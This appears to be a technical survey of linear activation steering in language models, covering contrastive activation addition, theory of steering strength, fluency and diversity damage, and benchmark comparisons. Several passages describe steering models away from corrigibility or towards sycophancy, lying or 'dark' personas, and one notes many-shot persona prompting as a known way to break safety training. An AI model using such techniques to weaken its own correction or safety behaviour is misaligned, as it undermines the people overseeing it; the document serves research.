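# Linear Activation Steering and Its Failure Modes: Fluency Loss, Diversity Collapse and Off-Target Effects

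## What is a linear steering vector, and what does it assume?

Linear activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining the model or rewording the prompt. It adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state as the model runs. This shifts the text towards, for example, more refusals, a warmer tone or talk of weddings. The method took its present form in 2023 and spread partly because it needs little computation. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed a vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the same model took ten minutes on two.

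Steering also has side effects. It can make text repetitive or incoherent, make outputs more alike, and change unrelated behaviours, and on some prompts it shifts the target behaviour in the wrong direction. One popular explanation is that steering treats the space of internal states as flat, when it may not be. Whether this is a good explanation depends on what the method does.

### Inside the model

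*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how a language model generates text. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. A lookup table turns each number into a vector, and a stack of layers transforms these vectors, mixing in information from the other tokens. After the last layer, a linear map gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

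An activation is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. In GPT-2-XL, a small model used in much of the early work, it is a list of 1,600 numbers. Each layer computes an update from the activation and adds it to the activation rather than replacing it. The running sum that passes through the layers is called the residual stream. Since the model already works by adding vectors to this stream, steering can simply add another.

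### The recipe

The common recipe, contrastive activation addition (CAA), starts from pairs of examples that differ in the target behaviour and in as little else as possible. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. One of them asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The positive example ends with the letter for "yes", the negative example with the letter for "no", and everything before the letter is identical. The researchers ran Llama 2 Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, on both versions, recorded the residual stream at the answer letter in one layer, and averaged over the whole set:

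v = mean(positive activations) − mean(negative activations)

During generation, the program then replaces the activation h at every position after the prompt:

h ← h + αv

The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α pushes away from the behaviour. On the 13-billion-parameter model, α = 1 raised the average probability of the "corrigible" answer (the one that accepts correction) from 0.57 to 0.83, and α = −1 lowered it to 0.45. For the sycophantic answer (the one that agrees with the user), steering in either direction lowered the probability, from 0.63 to 0.60 at α = 1 and to 0.56 at α = −1.

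Suppose a toy model has two-dimensional activations. Two cheerful sentences give (4, 3) and (6, 1), and two gloomy ones give (1, 2) and (3, 0). The means are (5, 2) and (2, 1), so the steering vector, their difference, is v = (3, 1). A new prompt has activation h = (1, 4). Adding αv moves it to (4, 5) at α = 1 and to (7, 6) at α = 2. Suppose the model then chooses between "great" and "awful" as the next word, and the score of "great" minus the score of "awful" equals the first coordinate minus the second. This gap is −3 before steering, −1 at α = 1 and 1 at α = 2, so the softmax gives "great" a probability of 5%, 27% and 73%, respectively.

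### Where the method came from, and what varies

Arithmetic on meanings predates steering vectors. In the word vectors of the early 2010s, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen". By 2022 researchers were steering whole language models with vectors, but they ran a new numerical search to find each one. Papers in 2023 mostly replaced the search with subtracting one vector from another.

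In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make language models more truthful by shifting the outputs of attention heads, the components in each layer that bring in information from other tokens. For each head, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to distinguish true answers from false ones using the head's output. They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes (48 in their main setting) and shifted each head's output in its "truthful" direction. On Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, the score for answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

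In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues made a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", a technique they called Activation Addition. With a vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank, GPT-2-XL produced wedding words in over 90% of completions at the best layer, against about 2% without steering. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou and colleagues used many pairs and took the first principal component of the differences, roughly the axis along which they vary most. CAA, published in December 2023, averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise expected from a single pair.

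The same month, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, dealt with behaviours that have no natural opposite, such as writing a fantasy story. They took the average activation over examples of the behaviour and subtracted the average over general text. Some subtraction is necessary because activations are centred away from zero, and an average over fantasy stories consists largely of this common offset. Without subtraction, their vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports all pointed to the same five words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous".

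Anyone who steers a model therefore has several settings to choose.

- **Layer.** Middle layers usually work best. Panickssery and colleagues found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They tried every layer with the same multiplier, though, and they concede that the best multiplier may differ by layer, since the length of the activations generally grows exponentially on the way up.
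- **Token positions.** Turner and colleagues steered some positions in the prompt, Jorgensen and colleagues the final token, and CAA covers everything after the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues suspect that steering so many positions limits how hard one can push before the text degrades.
- **Strength.** The published values are not comparable. Li and colleagues settled on α = 15, counted in standard deviations of the activations along the direction. Jorgensen and colleagues used 60 on GPT-2 Small and 3 on Llama 2. A value of α means little until one knows how long v is.
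- **Source of the vector.** Besides means, principal components and probes, *FishBack* (2026) lists vectors that stand for a whole task. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is another source. This is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions, many of which people can interpret. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, describe how researchers "clamp" such a direction, forcing its coefficient to a chosen value. Clamping is not quite addition, because the size of the shift then depends on the value that was there before.

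### The hypothesis behind it

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why adding a vector has such a specific effect. It holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space, and Elhage and colleagues popularised it in 2022. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, show that the field has since used the term loosely. The strong version covers all features and already has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle. The weak version covers only some features, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis, because it is so hard to refute and because a result for one feature in one model is little evidence about other features or models.

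Whether a feature appears linear also depends a lot on how it is defined. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy when distinguishing black stones from white, but 99% when distinguishing "my stone" from "your stone".

A direction that correlates with a behaviour may not produce that behaviour when used for steering. Park and colleagues (2024) distinguish measuring a concept with a linear probe from changing it by adding a vector. They prove that a suitable definition of length and angle unifies the two, but the proof covers only the last layer, and most steering is applied at much earlier layers. When Li and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B towards truthfulness, the probes' own directions, which were the best for detecting it, raised their combined score only from 30.5% to 34.8%. A random direction raised it to 31.2%, and the difference of means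 raised it to 42.3%.

Braun describes an ideal direction as one that is the same in every context, represents more of the concept as its magnitude increases, and is orthogonal to the directions of other concepts, so that changing one leaves the others unchanged. He thinks some features in transformers almost certainly don't meet all these conditions, but that meeting them partly is often enough.

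### Three assumptions inside "Euclidean"

Critics of linear steering say that it treats activation space as Euclidean, or flat. That description combines three assumptions that can fail independently.

One assumption is that a vector has the same effect from every starting point. The formula adds the same αv whatever h is, a drawback that *Representation Engineering* already noted. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises CAA more specifically for ignoring how much of the behaviour the context has already brought out, which means that α alone does not determine the result. The assumption fails even in the toy model. From (1, 4), a step of α = 1 raises the chance of "great" by 22 percentage points. From (6, 1), where the chance is already above 99%, the same step adds less than one point. The softmax causes this difference even though the toy's activation space is not curved,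 so unequal effects are not, by themselves, evidence of curvature.

Linear steering also assumes that a straight line is the right path between two activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes this using geodesics, the shortest paths between two points under a given distance measure. In Euclidean space, the geodesic from h₀ to h₁ is the line (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁, with t running from 0 to 1. Other distance measures give other paths, such as ones that stay near activations the model produces naturally. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) also treats the distance measure as a modelling choice, with linear steering as a special case.

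For a given α, the later layers receive only the activation h + αv. But α can take any value, so linear steering assumes that the later layers can use every point along this line, and that points in between carry intermediate amounts of the behaviour. This may not hold if the model represents a concept along a curve. For example, if the days of the week lie on a circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday crosses the inside of the circle, where there are no days.

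The remaining assumption is that ordinary length and angle measure how different two activations are for the model. In the toy model, (1, 4) is 3 units from (4, 4) and 4 units from (1, 8). If we multiply every first coordinate by ten and have the final step divide it by ten again, the model gives the same probabilities for every prompt, but the first distance becomes 30 while the second stays 4, so the nearer point is now the farther one. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states the general rule that, at the last layer, any invertible matrix can transform the activations without changing the probabilities, provided that a matching transformation of the token vectors cancels it.

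*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) concludes that, for hidden states in general, distances between output distributions have a special status that distances between activations lack. It proposes the Fisher metric, which measures a small change in an activation by how much it changes the next-token probabilities. *FishBack* derives a metric of this kind from the model itself, whereas *Curveball Steering* (2026) learns one from recorded activations. The same ambiguity affects the hypothesis behind steering, which *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

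Plain steering depends on ordinary distance less than one might expect. If we stretch the first coordinate in the toy example, both means and v stretch with it, so adding αv gives the same probabilities as before. Length and angle matter once we normalise v, take principal components, or compare two vectors by cosine similarity. Straight lines stay straight under this kind of stretching, so steering along them could be sound even in a model where ordinary distance is meaningless.

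### How researchers score steered text

A steering result needs at least two numbers, one for the target behaviour and one for the damage. The usual measure of damage to fluency is perplexity. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

where p comes from some language model. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Turner and colleagues had a separate GPT-3 model score the steered text in this way. On prompts that invite toxic replies, steering the model OPT cut the toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 and raised perplexity from 8.9 to 13.8. The measure has a blind spot, since a phrase repeated over and over is easy to predict and can earn an excellent score.

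Li and colleagues instead evaluated the steered model's own predictions. They reported its cross-entropy on web text (the logarithm of perplexity) and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities, which is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more.

Most researchers now measure the behaviour itself by using another language model as a judge. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate open-ended answers from 1 to 10 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. They warn that such ratings can shift with the wording of the judge's instructions, and they checked a sample by hand. Li and colleagues multiplied a score for truth by a score for informativeness, because a model could get a high truth score by answering "I have no comment" to every question.

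Diversity needs to be measured at two levels. Sample-level diversity is variety within one response, for example the share of its word sequences that occur only once. Set-level diversity is variety across many responses, for example how much they differ from one another on average. A model that answered every request with the same richly worded paragraph would have high sample-level diversity but no set-level diversity.

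Ability benchmarks test whether steering damages a model's knowledge. A common one is MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Panickssery and colleagues reduced each question to two options and recorded the probability the model gave to the right one, which was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. They concluded that steering had no significant effect. But guessing would score 0.5, so the worst case, subtracting the hallucination vector, removed nearly half of the model's margin over chance.

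## How does the output change as steering gets stronger?

People mostly choose the steering strength α by trial and error, because a small α has no visible effect and a large one ruins the text. As α grows, the target behaviour usually increases along an S-shaped curve, while the damage to the text starts slowly and then grows faster. Many words, including ones that fit the target, become more likely at first and then less likely.

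Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived these patterns from a model of language simple enough to solve on paper, then looked for them in eleven real models.

### A model small enough to solve

The theory starts with an artificial language. In the paper's example, the vocabulary has nine tokens in three groups: lowercase letters, capitals and Greek letters. Each group stands for a concept. Every context contains letters from one group only, such as "aab". For each context, every letter has a fixed probability of coming next, which is higher when the context is from the letter's own group.

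The model of this language stores one activation h for each context, with no layers to compute it, and training can set h to any value. A matrix W maps h directly to the token scores, Wh, and a softmax turns these into probabilities. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities equal the true ones. They compute v as the difference between the mean activation of contexts that belong to the target concept and that of contexts that do not.

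Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, a perfectly trained model must give token z the score log p(z | context), plus a constant that is the same for every token. Steering changes the scores from Wh to W(h + αv), which equals Wh + αWv. Since v is one average of activations minus another, Wv is one average of scores minus another. For token z it comes to

M(z) = mean of log p(z | c) over positive contexts − mean of log p(z | c) over negative contexts

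again up to a shared constant. Steering therefore adds αM(z) to the score of token z. The softmax cancels the shared constants and turns the addition into a multiplication:

new p(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

The paper calls M(z) the log-odds of the token. A token that is five times as likely after positive contexts as after negative ones has M = log 5, or about 1.6. Before the weights are divided by their total, steering at α = 1 multiplies this token's weight by 5, and steering at α = 2 multiplies it by 25.

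In this model, tokens of the target concept always have a positive M, and all other tokens have an M of zero or below, depending on the negative examples. Suppose the target is lowercase letters. If all the negative examples consist of capitals, capitals have a negative M and Greek letters have M = 0. If some of the negative examples are Greek, Greek letters have a negative M too. Even a token with M = 0 loses probability once the weights of the target tokens grow.

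An early measurement on a real model is consistent with this account. According to the formula, steering changes each token's log-probability by αM(z), minus a term shared by all tokens in that context. Turner and colleagues recorded these changes for about 500,000 tokens of web text and averaged them for each word that occurred often enough. The averages followed a bell curve for most words, but some words reliably gained probability, and a smaller set reliably lost a lesser amount. We would expect this pattern if a few words have a large positive M and most have an M near zero.

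### Most tokens rise and then fall

An invented prompt has four possible next tokens, A, B, C and D. Before steering, their probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and their values of M are −1, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. At α = 1, token C has a weight of 0.15 × exp(1.5) = 0.67. The four weights add up to 1.72, so C's new probability is 0.67 / 1.72 = 0.39. The last column gives the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. It is zero when one token has all the probability and 1.39 when the four tokens share it equally.

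| α | A (M = −1) | B (M = 0.5) | C (M = 1.5) | D (M = 2) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Token C triples its probability and then loses a good part of it, although steering favours it throughout. The reason lies in the rate at which a token's probability changes:

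rate of change of p(z) = p(z) × (M(z) − average M)

A token's probability rises as long as its M is above the average M, where each token is weighted by its current probability. Steering moves probability towards tokens with a high M, so the average climbs from about 0 at α = 0 to 1.05 at α = 1 and 1.56 at α = 2. Token B peaks at a probability of 0.34 near α = 0.45, when the average passes its M of 0.5. Token C peaks at 0.46 near α = 1.8. Only D, which has the highest M, keeps rising as α increases, and only A, which has the lowest, falls from the start.

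Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in their model, this holds for any vocabulary. Every token's probability has a single peak, except for the tokens with the highest or lowest M, and tokens outside the target concept always peak at a smaller α than tokens inside it. There can then be a useful range of strengths where unrelated words are already becoming less likely but the target words have not yet given way to one or two dominant tokens.

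The entropy in the table also rises before it falls. Mild steering moves probability from the dominant token to the others, while strong steering concentrates it on D. The initial rise depends on the starting probabilities. If they were in the opposite order, with D at 0.50 and A at 0.05, the entropy would fall from the first step.

The peaks also move with the prompt, because the average M depends on the starting probabilities. A strength that suits one prompt can be past the peak for another, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that α should ideally adapt to the prompt.

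### What the target gains and what the text loses

Adding up the probabilities of all target tokens gives a simpler curve. Call the total F. It changes at the rate

rate of change of F = F(1 − F) × (average M of target tokens − average M of the rest)

The last factor is always positive, so increasing α always makes the target concept more likely. The factor F(1 − F) is close to zero when F is near 0 or 1, so the curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. In the example, the target tokens B, C and D have a combined probability of 0.14 at α = −1, 0.50 at α = 0, 0.89 at α = 1 and 0.99 at α = 2.

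Raising α from 2 to 4 therefore adds only about one percentage point to the target concept, while D rises from 0.41 to 0.70 and the entropy falls by more than a third. Near the top of the S-curve, extra strength hardly changes how much of the target appears, but mostly changes which target words dominate.

If a concept contains neither a token with the highest M nor one with the lowest, its probability tends to zero under very strong steering in either direction. (One sentence in the paper says the probability returns to its unsteered value, but the theorem and its proof both give zero.) Park and colleagues, working with a similar model in 2024, had predicted that unrelated concepts keep their probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the earlier work assumed that the directions of different concepts are orthogonal. They add that experiments may miss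 these drops in probability. Researchers usually count how often a concept appears in sampled text, and a concept already too rare to appear in the samples can become far rarer without changing the count.

The theory measures damage as the rise in cross-entropy on the training text. For small α,

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ α² × variance of M

where the variance uses the unsteered next-token probabilities and is averaged over contexts. In the four-token example the variance is 1.11. The formula gives an increase of 0.56 nats at α = 1, and the exact value is 0.57. At α = 4 it gives 8.9 against an exact 5.5, so it is only good near zero.

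A model whose probabilities are exactly right has the lowest possible cross-entropy, so any change to them makes it worse. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe their result as a proof that steering necessarily degrades performance, but most of that conclusion follows from their assumption of perfect training. The increase in cross-entropy has no term proportional to α, so when α is small, halving it cuts the damage to about a quarter. The probability of the target concept, however, changes in proportion to α near zero. The first bit of steering therefore shifts the concept with little damage, and each further bit does more damage than the one before. The damage also depends on the variance, so it is large for a vector that favours some likely words heavily over others and zero for one that raises all the likely words equally.

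### The limit in a real transformer

The simplified model leaves out the later layers and the normalisation that real transformers contain. Normalisation rescales an activation to a standard length. In the common version, RMSNorm, an activation h with d coordinates becomes

LN(h) = √d × h / ‖h‖

with each coordinate then multiplied by a learned weight. Transformers apply it before the main computations in each layer and once more before the final map to token scores.

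Suppose we add αv to an activation h at some middle layer. By the last layer the activation is

h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) collects everything that the layers after the steering point have added. Each of those layers computes its update from a normalised input, so R(α) stays within fixed bounds however large α becomes. The prompt's own contribution, h, does not grow either. As α increases, αv dwarfs both, and the final normalisation then discards its length. The token scores approach W·LN(v), which contains the steering vector and the model's weights but nothing from the prompt.

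The two-dimensional toy model from the previous section illustrates how quickly this happens. The activations (1, 4) and (6, 1), from two different prompts, point about 67 degrees apart. After we add v = (3, 1) to both at α = 10, they are 7 degrees apart, and at α = 100 they are less than one degree apart. Normalisation then removes the difference in their lengths, so the later computation has almost no information left to distinguish the prompts.

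In the simplified model, all the probability goes to the tokens with the highest M as steering gets stronger, and the cross-entropy grows without bound. But in a transformer the normalised activation has a bounded length, so the scores stay finite, the probabilities settle at a fixed distribution over several words, and the cross-entropy levels off. If steering continues during generation, the model then draws every next word from this same distribution, whatever it has just written, which helps to explain the repetitive text that people see at high strengths.

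The limit holds for any nonzero v, whether or not v is a good steering vector or activation space is curved. But it describes only very large α. At the moderate strengths people use, the proofs cover only the simplified model, so evidence about transformers has to come from experiments.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested models that are small by current standards, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, sycophancy, mathematics and medicine. For each concept, another model, Gemma 3 12B, wrote 500 texts expressing it. The negative examples were either 500 texts on the opposite concept or 500 texts the tested model produced from an empty prompt. Runs with only ten texts of each kind showed the same patterns.

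The researchers took the eight most likely next tokens at α = 200 and traced their probabilities back to α = 0 to see whether individual tokens rose and then fell. Most peaked and a few kept rising, as predicted. At middle and late layers, the tokens also matched the concept. Steering towards joy favoured words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and steering towards mathematics favoured "algebra" and "Pythagorean". But because the researchers chose only the most likely tokens at α = 200, the plots provide little information about ordinary words.

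The cross-entropy results were the clearest. On one million tokens of web text, every model's cross-entropy rose as α moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large strengths. This U-shape around zero appeared even though no real model is perfectly trained. MMLU scores also declined as steering towards "evil" became stronger.

The evidence for the predicted S-curve was weaker, and the paper calls the prediction "more often true than false". At each strength, the models wrote 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether the concept was present. The curves were clean for joy but not for lying, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models. For some concepts and layers, a punctuation mark such as a hyphen or a full stop became the most likely token over a range of strengths. The output then degenerated and no longer contained the concept.

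Some of the mismatch came from the judge. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the curve rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from texts with words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. Giving the judge a more precise instruction, with examples of near misses, removed most of this early rise. The standard instruction also accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so text that scores near the top of the S-curve may still be unusable.

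The most serious gap is that M generally does not predict which tokens dominate under strong steering at intermediate layers, where most people steer. At the last layer, the dominant tokens did have extreme values of M, as the formula requires. Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, and the dominant tokens often had nothing to do with the concept. The shapes of the curves therefore carry over to real models much better than the formula that produced them.

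The shapes still help in choosing a steering strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest α before the model visibly degenerates, either by concentrating its probability on a few tokens or by producing output unrelated to the prompt. Within that range, they suggest picking the strength that brings out the concept most while keeping the rise in cross-entropy under a chosen limit. This takes less searching than trying values blindly.

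Any such search has to be repeated for each layer. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a study of steering with SAE features, a fixed set of coefficients worked at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model but broke the text at layer 24. The method scales its coefficients by the typical length of the activations, which was about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24, so the same setting made the steering about two and a half times as strong at layer 24.

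### Steering as a shift in belief

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) arrives at an S-curve from a different starting point. It treats a language model as if it held a degree of belief in each of several hidden concepts, for example that it is playing a psychopath or that it is its usual self. This account covers both steering and prompting with worked examples of the target behaviour.

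In Bayesian reasoning, the log-odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal its log-odds beforehand plus a term for the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues assign the examples in the prompt to the evidence term. They assign steering to the prior, meaning the belief before any evidence. The justification is the linear representation hypothesis. If a concept has its own direction, nearly orthogonal to the others, and a logistic classifier can read it off, then adding α times that direction raises the log-odds by the same amount for every input. The result is

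log-odds of the target concept = aα + b + γN^(1−δ)

Here b is the initial log-odds, a measures how strongly the vector acts, N is the number of examples in the prompt, γ is the weight of an example, and δ discounts later examples, so that each adds less than the one before. The logistic function converts the log-odds into the probability of an answer that fits the concept. This probability follows an S-curve in α and another in N^(1−δ).

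Steering strength and the number of examples in the prompt both add to the log-odds of the target concept, so more of one can make up for less of the other. With invented values of a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the log-odds reach zero at 36 examples without steering, at 16 examples when α = 1, and at 4 when α = 2. Beyond this crossover, the target concept is the more likely one. The same increase in α changes the probability more near the crossover than far from it. Raising α from 0.5 to 1.5 takes the probability from 27% to 73% with 16 examples, but only from 0.7% to 4.7% with none.

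For the main test, they asked Llama 3.1 8B yes-or-no questions about whether it would say a given statement, where an answer could fit one of five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, or convinced that life has no meaning. The prompts contained up to 128 examples of answers in character, a technique others have used to break models' safety training. The researchers averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts at each of 29 steering strengths and 25 example counts. They fitted the four constants for each persona, leaving out about three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicting the results at those strengths.

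The predictions for the left-out strengths correlated with the measured averages at r = 0.98, and the correlation for the number of examples at the crossover was 0.97. The overall fit was about as good for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. It was 0.96 on a task where the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels for financial news, with three possible answers, and 0.87 on personas the model already tended towards, such as one interested in science.

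These are strong results for an equation with four constants, but they concern averages and do not show that the equation predicts the answer to any single prompt. Most of the left-out strengths also lay between strengths used in the fit, which makes them easier to predict. The method had no clear effect on one model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

The equation resembles the reweighting formula, since log-odds change linearly with α in both, but it applies to a concept rather than to particular words. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, a concept is a set of words, and steering favours the same words after every prompt. That could not produce the persona results. The persona's answer was "yes" to half of the statements and "no" to the other half, so a vector that simply favoured "yes" would gain on one half what it lost on the other. The layers after the steering point must combine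 the vector with the question to produce "yes" in some cases and "no" in others. The belief model allows for this because steering acts on the concept, and the answer still depends on the question.

The straight line held only for strengths between −3 and 3 for the three "dark" personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. Beyond that, the probability of the persona's answer drifted to 0.5 even with many examples in the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues take this to mean that strong steering pushes activations outside the region where the model represents the belief linearly. The transformer's behavior in the limit of strong steering suggests a simpler explanation that doesn't require such a region. If the output no longer depends on the prompt, the model gives the same answer to every question, and any fixed answer fits the persona half the time.

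### Where the straight line bends

The belief equation has no term that would make steering fail at high strengths. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds one. It uses pairs of answers to the same question, one expressing the concept and the other its opposite, and separates preference from utility. Preference is the log-odds of the first answer against the second. Utility, the paper's measure of whether the model still does the task, is the log-odds that the model gives either of the two answers rather than something else.

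In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, preference typically changed in a straight line for small α, then bent, and then flattened out. Utility was highest near α = 0, stayed close to its maximum over a narrow range, and then declined until it levelled off. This agrees with the calculation above in which the gain starts in proportion to α and the damage in proportion to α². Xu and colleagues describe the preference curve by

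preference log-odds = (aα + β) × D(α) + b

where β depends on the input and b is an offset. The factor D(α) is close to 1 over the straight part of the curve and shrinks as α moves further out. They interpret it as a loss of validity: the activation leaves the region that the model's ordinary activations occupy, and the later layers can no longer decode it properly. Utility follows the same kind of decay without the aα term.

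For difference-of-means vectors, the fitted curves accounted for at least 95% of the variation in preference and 97% in utility, but this is weak evidence for the interpretation. D(α) has three adjustable constants for positive α and three more for negative α, and with that many, almost any smooth curve that rises, bends and flattens would fit well. The constants were also fitted to the output curves, not taken from measured distances in activation space. The utility measure is flawed because it counts only the two prepared answers as success, so a model loses utility if it moves to a third answer that is equally good but worded differently.

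Xu and colleagues obtained very similar curves by fine-tuning part of the model's weights, or training a small correction to them with LoRA, and then scaling the trained change up and down. Preference again rose and flattened, and utility again peaked near zero, so the flattening is not specific to adding the same fixed vector to every activation.

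## Why does steered text lose fluency, and what prevents it?

Steering can spoil a text in several ways. Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg while a vector pushes the model towards weddings. These invented answers show four kinds of breakdown:

- **Repetition:** "Boil the wedding, the wedding, the wedding, the wedding"
- **Truncation:** "Boil the"
- **Word salad:** "Egg veil boil of ring under the bride six"
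- **Drift from the question:** "Every couple wants a perfect day. Book the venue early."

Perplexity reliably detects only the word salad. It does not detect loops, and it can miss a truncated answer made of ordinary words or the answer about venues, which is good English. A study that reports only perplexity can therefore miss much of the damage.

Models can also loop without steering. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that steer models towards the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Four of the models, including GPT-2 XL, looped even when unsteered if they always picked the most likely next token. The researchers therefore lowered the scores of tokens that had already appeared, in both steered and unsteered runs. Such a penalty also hides some of the repetition that steering causes, so repetition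 rates are hard to compare between studies with different settings.

### When collapse sets in

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* (ICML 2026) focuses on repetition and truncation, and sets a numerical criterion for each. It applies CAA to open-ended answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for seven behaviours relevant to AI alignment. Under some conditions the text collapsed abruptly. The risk of collapse depended on the behaviour and on whether the vector pushed towards or away from it. A strength that is safe for one vector can therefore be unsafe for another, or for the same vector with its sign reversed.

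The reweighting formula from the simplified model could explain this asymmetry. A model ends its answer when it produces a special end token. Suppose this token has a probability of 0.5% at each position, so that answers average 200 tokens. If its log-odds M is 2.3, steering at α = 1 multiplies its weight by 10. Its probability rises to about 4.8%, and the average answer shrinks to 21 tokens. At α = −1, the probability falls to about 0.05%, and the model writes until it reaches its length limit, which gives it more opportunity to fall into loops. The same vector would then cause truncation in one direction and repetition in the other. This is a prediction of the formula, not a finding of the collapse study.

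*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) gives a less direct example from steering Llama 3.2 1B on an open-ended refusal task. Setting α = 1 corrected 73% of the answers that had lacked the target behaviour, but α = 1.5 corrected only 5%. Perplexity rose only from 5.8 to 7.6, which would not have suggested such a large drop.

### How much fluency steering costs

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on a much larger scale than earlier work. They tried to bring 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary instructions, using versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

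score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, but changing the 1 to a 0 lowers the overall score to 0, so a method cannot make up for broken text by mentioning the concept more often. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions for each concept and method, then tested the best strength on five other instructions.

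| Method | Mean overall score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction found by training | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

The lowest overall score above zero is 1, which an answer gets by scoring 1 on everything. An average of 0.239 therefore means that fewer than a quarter of the answers steered with a difference of means scored above zero on all three measures, even though the strength had been tuned for each concept. We can't tell from the average which scores were zero. Some vectors may have ruined the text, and others may have left it fluent but without the concept. Wu and colleagues found that the instruction score fell steadily with strength for every method. The concept score rose and then fell at the earlier layers they tested, but mostly kept rising at the later ones.

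*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts the poor result for SAE features. AxBench relied on feature descriptions written by another language model, and a feature with a wrong description will seem to steer badly. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used the topic tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. They labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active on posts with that tag and rarely on others. They kept the 50 best matches and used them to steer Gemma 2 9B. On several of the site's forums, the average score came close to AxBench's LoRA scores of 0.60 and 0.58 for that model, but remained below the score for prompting.

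This shows that bad labels explain much of the original failure, but not that SAE steering performs as well as LoRA. The LoRA scores come from AxBench's concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not fine-tune on the new labels. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, probably because they were simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "*controlled* damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

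*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) scored coherence separately. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to writing in capitals, and had GPT-4.1 rate the answers from 0 to 100. Steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, against about 88 for prompted ones. They averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question, against 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for prompted GPT-4. Steering therefore harmed relevance about as much as coherence.

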